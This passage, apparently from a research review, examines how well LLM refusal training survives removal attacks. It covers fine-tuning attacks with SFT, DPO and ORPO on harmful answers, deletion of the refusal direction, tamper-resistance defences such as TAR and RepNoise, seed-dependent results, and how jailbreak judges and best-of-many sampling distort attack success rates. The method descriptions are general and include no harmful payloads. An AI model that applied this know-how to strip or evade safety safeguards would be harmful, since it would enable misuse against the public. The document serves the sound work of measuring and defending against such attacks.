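The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The branches differ in data and training, and reasoning before answering may also account for part of the gap. When Latif and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode without changing the weights, the unsafe rate rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points, depending on the model's size. The increase for the 8B model could have been due to chance.

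Ettinger and colleagues' own safety tests, on which a higher score is better, gave somewhat different results. The 7B Think model scored 65.8 after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL, so DPO appears to have helped a little. The Instruct model scored 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6 after the same stages. A training stage can therefore raise measured safety on one test and lower it on another, even when the checkpoints are the same.

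The amount of training within a stage can matter as much as adding the stage. When Ettinger and colleagues extended RL for the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Both versions were trained with SFT, DPO and RL, and their RL data had no safety category.

### RL without the earlier stages

Ettinger and colleagues also trained five 7B models, called RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model. With SFT and DPO out of the way, one might expect these models to reveal the effect of RL itself. Latif and colleagues found that their unsafe rates ranged from far below the base model's to far above it:

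| Tasks used in RL | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Mixture of all the tasks | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| General chat | 55.7 | 59.3 |

The five models share a base model and an RL algorithm, yet their rates on SORRY-Bench span 45 points. The choice of reward clearly matters, as well as the use of RL. For general chat, another model scored the quality of each answer, which may have taught the model being trained to answer nearly everything as fully as possible. A reward that gives unsafe answers zero, like the one in GPT-5's safety training, should have the opposite effect.

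The low rate for instruction following is harder to explain. The reward in that run came from programs that check whether an answer obeys constraints such as a required format, and both refusals and harmful answers could satisfy many of these constraints. The runs used different prompts and prompt templates, so the reward may not explain all the differences between their rates. These rates were also measured without a removal attack, so the instruction-following model's refusals could still be easy to remove.

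### Durability at successive checkpoints

Open pipelines let researchers attack the same model after each training stage. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) identified ten series of models for which every post-training stage is public, drawn from OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, and used them to study how models respond to dialects in *Answering in the User's Variety*. Tests that try to remove refusals at each stage seem to be rare for Olmo, Tülu 3 and Zephyr.

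In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied an attack on OLMo 2 1B that deletes the refusal direction from the model's internal states while the model runs. The results link the attack's success to the wording of the refusals in the training data.

If most refusals start with the same word, training pushes the model's internal states in nearly the same direction for every harmful prompt, and an attacker can cancel most of the effect by removing that direction. Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which indicates roughly how many directions the change is spread over. For the first words of the refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same word, and 10 if ten first words are equally common.

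In controlled fine-tuning, models whose refusals opened in more varied ways had higher internal stable ranks, and the attack worked less well on them. A later training stage that made refusals more uniform could therefore make them easier to remove, whatever method that stage used. Researchers could check this by counting the opening words of refusals at each checkpoint.

Measuring safety before an attack is a poor substitute for attacking each checkpoint. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with methods that steer a model's internal states. DPO had the lowest attack success rate under two prompting attacks, both before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data, but its rate also rose the most, by an average of 27 points. The training stage that makes a model look safest can therefore lose the most of its gains in later fine-tuning, even if the model remains the safest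 of those compared.

Suppose a researcher attacks two adjacent checkpoints and finds that the DPO model gives harmful answers 5 percentage points less often than the SFT model it was trained from. Both models share the same base model and SFT, so neither can explain the gap on its own. The gap is an estimate of the effect of this DPO stage, with its data and settings, on this SFT model. The researcher can't tell from it what DPO would have done to the base model, or whether more SFT would have worked as well.

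Another control that can narrow down the cause is to continue SFT on just the chosen answers from the DPO data, as Ettinger and colleagues did for the Think model. The average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. Extra training on good answers therefore can't explain DPO's gain in ability, and the contrast with the rejected answers must have mattered. The same control would work in comparisons of durability.

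Comparing two checkpoints also captures only one training run of each stage. Kou and colleagues repeated one DPO stage four times from the same OLMo 2 checkpoint, with extra pairs that taught the model to match a user's dialect. The gain on their measure ranged from 0.023 to 0.090. Refusals may vary less between runs, but one pair of checkpoints can't show whether they do.

Developers also choose which checkpoints to release. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, and picked models partly by reading their answers. They also started the Instruct RL stage from two different DPO models before choosing the final model. Before attributing a difference to RL, a researcher should check that the final model was trained from the released DPO checkpoint.

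## The choice and strength of the attack

Two adjacent checkpoints from an open pipeline differ only in the last stage of training, but comparing them still requires choosing an attack. The same attack can be better suited to removing one method's refusals than another's. The ranking of methods can change with the type of attack, its budget, or even the order of its data.

### How an attack can favour one method

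A method has an advantage when the attack resembles one it was trained to withstand. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, measured this for their own defence, TAR (tampering attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its main version is meant to block knowledge rather than preserve refusals, so the model should still score about 25% on a multiple-choice biosecurity test, the result of guessing, after an attacker has tried to teach it the subject. The researchers trained one version with a particular family of attacks included in the simulations and another without it. After real attacks from that family, the first version scored 29.7% and the second 58.7%. Averaged over all 26 attacks in the study, the scores were much closer, at 35.2% and 44.9%.

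Ordinary safety training can create the same advantage by accident. A developer who includes many disguised requests in the safety data prepares the model for prompting attacks that use similar disguises, but perhaps not for fine-tuning. However, in experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, later fine-tuning seemed to weaken refusals slightly more when its data resembled the safety data.

An attack may also act on the part of the model where one method happens to store its refusals. Labunets found that deleting the refusal direction works best on models whose refusals depend on few directions. Comparisons that use this attack therefore favour methods that spread refusals over many directions. A defence against one kind of attack can also make another kind more effective. Representation Rerouting changes how a model represents harmful requests internally. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned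 Llama-3-8B-Instruct in five ways and then tried prompting attacks on it, the average ASR was 84.8% with this defence and 72.5% without it.

Testing only with fine-tuning can miss weaknesses that other attacks would expose. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences built against fine-tuning are also vulnerable to simpler kinds of attack.

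Finally, a researcher may tune the attack on one model and reuse the settings on another. These invented figures are ASRs in percent:

| Attack settings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on A | 80 | 50 |
| Tuned on B | 60 | 82 |

B looks 30 points more durable than A when the attack's settings are tuned on A, but the two are practically tied when the attack uses the best settings for each. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning every attack separately for every model.

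### Gemma 2 and the attacker's objective

Attackers can use the same training objectives as developers. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* compares six fine-tuning attacks on four released chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were forms of SFT on harmful answers. The other two were DPO and ORPO, with the harmful answer as the chosen response and the refusal as the rejected one. Three judge models voted on the answers to 1,900 harmful requests.

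Gemma 2 resisted all four SFT attacks, and only ORPO removed its refusals effectively. A study that used only SFT attacks would have ranked Gemma 2 as clearly the most durable of the four models. Its rank therefore depends on the attacker's training objective.

ORPO may have succeeded because it combines SFT on the harmful answer with a contrast between that answer and the refusal, whereas the other attacks used only one of these. The researchers also looked at which words Gemma 2's intermediate layers favoured in response to one harmful request. After an SFT attack, the deeper layers still favoured words of apology. After DPO they favoured hesitant words, and after ORPO harmful ones. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single request.

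The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective. The DPO and ORPO attacks also trained on the refusals, which the SFT attacks did not use, and ran at a lower learning rate. The lower rate makes it unlikely that ORPO was more effective only because it took larger steps, but an SFT attack tuned for Gemma 2 might still have worked.

The ranking of the attacks also depended on the number of training examples. With only 13, the most efficient SFT attack did serious damage to every model except Gemma 2. ORPO needed more examples but eventually produced higher rates of unsafe answers.

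Google used RLHF in Gemma 2's post-training, but GLM-4's developers also used it, and GLM-4 was among the models that failed after 13 examples. RLHF alone therefore does not explain Gemma 2's resistance. The researchers suspect that the models' safety data made the difference, but they could not check because the developers had not released it.

An objective that is good at removing refusals isn't necessarily good at teaching them. When the researchers tried to restore safety to the attacked models, DPO was generally the most effective method, though it somewhat reduced general ability. They attribute the reversal partly to the data. The refusals an attacker wants to suppress are formulaic, which gives ORPO a clear target, while the safe answers used to repair a model are more varied.

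### Budgets and crossing curves

A single ASR describes an attack that stopped at a particular point. A curve of harm against the number of attack steps gives more information, and the curves of two models can cross. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing start at *L* and fall by *r* with every step. After *t* steps, its rate of harmful answers is

$$H(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{L-rt}}$$

Let model A start at *L* = 6 and lose 0.10 per step, and model B start at *L* = 4 and lose 0.05. Their rates of harmful answers, in percent, are:

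| Attack steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 60 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| 100 | 98.2 | 73.1 |
| 200 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The curves cross where the difference in starting points equals the difference in accumulated losses, here at 2/0.05 = 40 steps. A researcher who stops at 20 steps will prefer A's training method, one who stops at 60 will prefer B's, and one who continues to 200 will find no difference. Real attacks don't progress at a constant rate, but their curves can cross too.

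*TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures a model's safety throughout the attack and integrates the resulting curve to get one number. This uses more of the information, but the ranking can still depend on where the attack stops. In the example, the average rate of harmful answers is 6.2% for A and 7.3% for B up to step 50, but 11.5% for A and 9.8% for B up to step 60.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 examples. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability and harmfulness, which they scored from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT scale.

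All 72 defended models ended more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average (range 0.022 to 0.520). Even a small increase counts here, so the comparison with undefended models matters more. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. These results are too close together for ranking the defences at that budget to be useful.

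The exception was a defence called VAA on the Zephyr model, whose harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful fine-tuning. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable at release, answering 42.5% of general questions correctly against 66.4% for the undefended model. Some of its low harmfulness may therefore reflect weak answers rather than refusals. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness under VAA peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to guessing, so the model would be of little use to an attacker.

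Zloczower and colleagues explain the erosion by how the defences work. Each prepares the model for a limited attacker. One family of defences, for example, solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{align}(\theta+\delta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *L_align* measures how badly the model does on safety and general tasks, and δ is a change from a bounded set Δ, applied to the weights or to internal activations. The objective protects against changes within Δ, but enough further training takes the model outside Δ. FRPO, the form of online RL that Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed, similarly protects only within a KL distance ρ.

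The experiment used only one seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. The early points on each curve also come from attacks scheduled for the full three passes, so an attacker limited to fewer steps could plan a shorter run that does more damage by the same step.

Crossing curves also appear in real data. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) proposed BECON, a defence designed to place the released model on a plateau, where a small step of harmful fine-tuning brings little progress. They compared it with TAR and with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from defended versions of Llama-2-7B after increasingly long attacks.

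| Passes through the attack data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 75 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON is ahead of RepNoise after 5 and 10 passes, behind after 20 and 50, and slightly ahead again after 75. The second reversal is weak evidence. Judging by the percentages, the test used about 700 requests, so chance in which requests were chosen could easily produce a gap of 3 points. The first reversal involves much larger gaps but depends heavily on the seed.

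### One attack, several seeds

Nguyen, Le and colleagues ran the 20-pass attack with three seeds. The percentages of harmful answers were:

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

RepNoise looks 12 points safer than BECON with the first seed alone, but BECON looks 20 points safer with the second and 12 points safer with the third. The 20-pass figures in the previous table match the first seed, so RepNoise's large lead there may be due to chance.

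Three seeds are also too few to rank BECON and RepNoise. BECON's average is about 7 points lower than RepNoise's, but the standard error of the difference is about 9 points because RepNoise's results vary so much across seeds. Testing a larger number of harmful requests would not help, because the uncertainty comes from variation between attack runs. The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on this variation, which may differ between methods.

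### The dispute over TAR and RepNoise

Seeds were also central to an earlier dispute. RepNoise's developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues retested the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

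A re-evaluation of RepNoise used the original code, data and settings but shuffled the attack data, which the original evaluation had not done, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published results fell within the range of the new runs, so they were reproducible, but they came from a run that happened to favour the defence.

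The results for TAR were similar. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the biosecurity test to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the score of the model before TAR. They also repeated the attacks on both defences with different training software. This made the attacks more consistent and, on RepNoise, about as effective as on the undefended model.

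Two further tests cast doubt on whether the defences had removed anything. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity test in the standard format, but above 45% when researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged two faults. The data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities had contained a significant amount of the restricted material. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, changing the question format no longer raised the model's score. Qi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the retrained model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

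The other fault was in a software library that replaced the researchers' seeds with a default one. As a result, TAR had been trained against simulated attacks that went through their data in the same orders as the test attacks. With the fault corrected, TAR's resistance varied with the seed at 1,000 steps, but Tamirisa and colleagues found it consistent at 500 steps for nearly all attacks.

The revised results average three seeds per attack. Biosecurity accuracy after the attacks was 35.2% with TAR, 61% to 66% with four other methods, and 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR still has a real effect after the correction, but the claimed resistance falls from thousands of steps to hundreds. Its developers also say that its resistance varies against attacks that train only small parts added to the model.

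The version of TAR that protects refusals did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, its average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama chat model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What carries over to ordinary safety training

Most of this evidence concerns special defences rather than plain SFT, DPO or online RL. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* is the exception. It attacked ordinary chat models, but their training differed in too many ways to compare methods.

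The lessons about procedure also apply to models aligned with plain SFT or DPO, because any fine-tuning attack has a budget, a random data order and a software implementation, however the model learned to refuse. These models' refusals probably also erode under continued training. Plain SFT and DPO include nothing designed to withstand later weight changes, so there is little reason to expect the refusals they produce to last longer than those of models trained to withstand such changes.

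Results may vary less between seeds for an ordinary chat model than for TAR. Qi and colleagues found that TAR caused very large gradients at the start of an attack, which could disrupt training in some runs and not in others. Results from BECON and RepNoise suggest that the variation between seeds can differ widely. BECON's three scores were within 3 points of each other, while RepNoise's spanned 29. The rankings of special defences also provide no evidence on whether DPO beats SFT.

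### Worst-case scores and a fixed common attack

A researcher can give every model one fixed attack or search for the most damaging attack on each. With a fixed attack *a₀*, the difference between methods 1 and 0 is

$$\Delta_{fixed} = ASR(m_1; a_0) - ASR(m_0; a_0)$$

With a search over a set of attacks *A*, all within the same budget, it is

$$\Delta_{worst} = \max_{a\in A} ASR(m_1; a) - \max_{a\in A} ASR(m_0; a)$$

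The two can have opposite signs, as in these invented ASRs:

| Attack | Method 0 | Method 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60 | 40 |
| ORPO | 65 | 75 |
| Prompting | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 52 | 45 |
| Worst case | 65 | 75 |

Method 1 is better by 20 points under the SFT attack and by 7 on average, but worse by 10 under ORPO, the strongest attack on both models. A determined attacker would use ORPO, so method 1's advantage under the other attacks would offer no protection.

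The average also depends on which attacks a researcher includes. In TAR's original evaluation, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variants of the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data. Qi and colleagues point out that two attacks using low-rank adapters broke the defence but had only a fourteenth of the weight in the average.

Worst-case scoring suits a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, or a regulator assessing that decision, because one successful attack is enough for misuse. A fixed attack suits researchers who want to know what a training method changes, because it keeps the procedure constant and takes less work. If the fixed attack is harmless fine-tuning, the result also helps developers who worry that customers will accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

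The worst case is harder to measure fairly because it depends on how long the researcher searches. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.3 on each run, at least one of five independent runs will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A researcher who attacks a rival's method 20 times and their own five times will favour their own, even without meaning to. Unstable methods also do worse when only the most harmful run counts. At 20 passes, RepNoise is about 7 points behind BECON on average over the three seeds, but 17 points behind on the most harmful run. The larger gap is the relevant one for an attacker who can discard failed runs.

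The search also needs a limit on how much general ability the model may lose, as in *TamperBench*. If the attacks are strong enough, every method may end up with nearly the same score, as the six defences did on Llama-3.1. A weaker fixed attack might still show that DPO's refusals last longer than SFT's. That difference could matter to a company whose customers fine-tune its models for ordinary work, even if it would hardly delay someone determined to remove the refusals.

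## How harmfulness is judged and scored

Running one fixed attack or searching for the worst one produces hundreds or thousands of answers, and a judge has to decide which are harmful. Reading them all would take people too long, so most studies use a rule or another language model as the judge. The ranking of alignment methods can depend on the judge's mistakes and on how researchers turn its verdicts into a score.

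### Kinds of judge

Early studies searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that an answer can contain none of the phrases and still give no help. Other studies borrowed classifiers built for content moderation. These detect harmful text, but an answer can be toxic without fulfilling the request, or dangerous while using neutral language. Newer judges compare the answer with the request.

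| Judge | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | The answer contains no phrase from a list |
| Moderation classifier, such as Llama Guard | The text falls into a category of unsafe content |
| HarmBench classifier | The answer is an instance of the harmful behavior described |
| JailbreakBench | A language model gives a single overall verdict of harmful |
| StrongREJECT | The answer is not a refusal and is specific and convincing enough |
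| JADES | The answer covers enough of the smaller questions into which a language model splits the request |
| People | Whatever their instructions define as harmful |

StrongREJECT's score for an answer is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, counted an attack as successful only if the score exceeded 0.5, so an answer rated 3 on both scales just missed.

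Human raters also need a definition of harmfulness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge errors, had human raters place answers on five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance and above as harmful. The raters assessed whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. A chemist checking whether the instructions would work would label some of the same answers differently. Two judges may therefore disagree because they are measuring different things.

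### Answers that judges misread

Training methods can leave models with different styles of answering, and some styles are harder to judge. If a model was trained by SFT on refusals that all begin with "I cannot", a judge that checks answers against a list of refusal phrases can easily recognize its refusals. A model trained with online RL may refuse in words that aren't on the list, and the judge will then count its refusals as harmful answers.

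Chouldechova and colleagues report that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also cite an attack for which the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. The rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Determining which order was right would require human labels.

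A reasoning model's safety score also depends on whether the judge scores its reasoning or its final answer. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives safety results for 81,970 prompts. The average safety score was 98.2% for the final answers but 92.6% for the reasoning that led to them, so the apparent rate of unsafe output is about four times as high if the judge scores only the reasoning. Some of that reasoning may be harmful, and some may mention dangerous material only to decide against providing it. A comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary SFT model therefore has to specify which text the judge receives.

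Judges that look for compliance and judges that look for harm can score partial help differently. A model trained, like GPT-5, to give as much help as the policy allows may answer a dangerous question with general safety information. A compliance judge may count this answer as a failure of the safety training, while a harm judge may count it as a success. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) scored the same fine-tuned models with a compliance judge and with Llama Guard, and found that the two measures did not align.

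An attack can also damage a model so badly that its answers stop making sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data sets and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some models replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although they contained nothing useful. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, an answer with no relevant content counts as a refusal. If an attack leaves one method's model fluent and the other's incoherent, the incoherent model could therefore look less safe under Llama Guard but safer under StrongREJECT.

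### How judge errors reverse a ranking

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If α is the true rate of harmful answers, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

$$\text{expected ASR} = TPR\cdot\alpha + FPR\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, half of each system's answers are actually harmful (α = 0.5), and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the expected attack success rate is 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, but 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. So it isn't enough to check that a judge is equally accurate on both systems.

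A judge that makes more errors on one model than another can also score the safer model as more harmful. Suppose model S learned short refusals through SFT, while model R learned through online RL to explain its refusals at length. If the judge sometimes misclassifies those explanations as harmful help, R can score as more harmful than S even if it complies with fewer harmful requests.

| | Model S | Model R |
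|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers, α | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Contribution of harmful answers to the ASR | 0.285 | 0.238 |
| Contribution of harmless answers to the ASR | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| Expected ASR | 0.30 | 0.35 |

R is 5 points safer, but the judge's scores make it look 5 points less safe. With the other figures unchanged, the order reverses once the judge's false positive rate on R exceeds about 8%.

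False positives distort ASR most when few answers are harmful, because the judge then has more harmless answers to misjudge. If a stronger attack raised the true rate to 0.90 for both models, R's false positives would add only 1.5 points to its ASR. The same judge can therefore distort a test that uses light fine-tuning much more than one that uses a strong attack.

### Correcting for the errors

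Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{ASR - FPR}{TPR - FPR}$$

This gives (0.299 − 0.02)/0.93 = 0.30 for S and (0.35 − 0.15)/0.80 = 0.25 for R, which restores the correct order. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

People have to label answers to measure the judge's error rates. The TPR is measured on the answers they consider harmful and the FPR on those they consider harmless, so labelling only the answers that the judge flagged is not enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains after the correction. By this formula, even with an unlimited number of test requests, researchers comparing S and R would need about 800 labelled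 answers (200 harmful and 200 harmless from each model) before a 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap excluded zero.

Most of the uncertainty comes from R's harmless answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more labels of the type that contributes most to the uncertainty. Doing this across both models would reduce the total to about 500.

Labelling only one model's answers and using its error rates for both models saves work, but the correction can then fail. If S's error rates were used for R, R's corrected rate would be 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the two models would stay in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse result with real data. The judge assessed whether two models had answered biology questions correctly, so the rates are for correct answers rather than harmful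 ones. Gemma 3 12B's true rate was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead (points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction increased the error under both judges, and the true value lay well outside its confidence intervals. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful (−63.5 to +52.8 points for Mistral Large). Both judges could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, so TPR − FPR was close to zero. The correction divides by this difference, which greatly magnifies small errors in the estimated rates.

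Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to refine them. It got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. With a judge this poor, collecting more human labels or finding another judge may help more than looking for a better correction.

### How well judges agree with people

Recent estimates of judge accuracy range from about 95% to below 50%, mainly because the studies tested judges on different kinds of answers. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers to prompting attacks, using the same underlying language model for every judge that needed one. One of the sets, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models, each labelled by three people who agreed fairly closely (Krippendorff's α of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement). JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of these answers, StrongREJECT on 89.5%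 and HarmBench on 88.3%.

The other set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out explicit refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. People had labelled 73 of the 330 answers as successful attacks. The counts below are calculated from Mu's percentages.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Harmful answers found (of 73) | False alarms (of 257) | ASR by this judge (%) |
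|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2 | 67 | 10 | 23.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0 | 65 | 15 | 24.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5 | 55 | 30 | 25.8 |

The true rate was 22.1%, so JailbreakBench was off by less than 4 points even though it misjudged 48 answers, because its misses and false alarms partly cancelled out. They might not cancel out for a model with a different mix of answers, so an ASR close to the human figure on one model doesn't validate the judge for another. High agreement can also be misleading, since a judge that called every answer harmless would agree with people 77.9% of the time on this set.

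The judges placed in broadly the same order on both sets. JADES came first even on JailMeter-Eva, which a different group had built alongside its own judge. However, Mu neither ranked models nor tested answers from models that had undergone a fine-tuning attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four trained judges performed close to chance on 6,642 labelled answers from four models under five attacks. For harmful requests sent without any disguise, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

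These figures describe hard cases. The labelled sample contained only answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful, balanced so that half truly were. It therefore included few clear refusals, which any judge gets right. The low accuracy doesn't contradict Mu's results, nor does it mean that a judge errs on half of all answers in an ordinary test. The 13-point difference between Llama and Gemma is more relevant to comparisons of training methods, because it shows that a judge's accuracy on difficult answers can depend on which model wrote them.

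Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge changes rankings. They ran eight prompting attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests, and used three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Translating the requests into languages with little training data had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) of the eight attacks when judged by refusal phrases, 96.0%, and the lowest when judged by Qwen3, 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

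The models' ranking was more stable. The table gives ASRs in percent, averaged over all eight attacks and for PAIR alone, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request.

| Attack | Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Refusal phrases | 44.8 | 86.8 | 73.5 |
| All eight | Trained classifier | 14.8 | 27.5 | 17.8 |
| All eight | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 47.3 | 23.3 |
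| PAIR | Refusal phrases | 88 | 96 | 90 |
| PAIR | Trained classifier | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| PAIR | Qwen3 | 8 | 34 | 20 |

On average across the attacks, Llama 2 was the safest and Vicuna the least safe under every judge. With PAIR alone, Llama 2 was the least safe according to the classifier but the safest according to Qwen3. Each PAIR figure comes from a single run on 50 requests, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Large differences between models can evidently persist when the judge changes, but differences between training methods are often much smaller than the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna.

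Reading a sample of answers from each model is a safeguard that takes little effort. It would have shown that the DPO run by Menezes and colleagues had failed.

### One attempt or the best of many

Some studies let a model answer each request once. Others sample many answers and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

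$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues used 392 because one study had allowed its own attack 392 answers per request and a rival attack only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also measured the effect of repetition without any attack. When they sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes answers highly varied, the ASR was 83%.

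Changing the number of attempts per request can reverse which of two models looks safer. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Their ASRs are 20% and 5% with one attempt, but 20% and 92% with 50. A training method that makes a model's answers more uniform could therefore look better in a test with many attempts, even if it does worse with one.

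Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the judge will mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if every answer were harmless. In their experiment, Llama 2 answered 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. The ASR was 100% with refusal phrases, 80% with the trained classifier, 50% with Qwen3 and about 42% based on an informal reading. With a single attempt per request, it was 0% with all three judges. Repeated sampling therefore seems to have produced real harmful answers as well as many false positives.

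In one comparison of attacks, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This correction moved an attack that tries many small variations of each request from the highest ASR to the lowest.

Since real attackers can try again, a score based on many attempts is often more realistic, but it requires a judge with very few false positives. Researchers can also publish the one-attempt rate beside it, using the answers they already have.

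### Harmless requests in harmful sets

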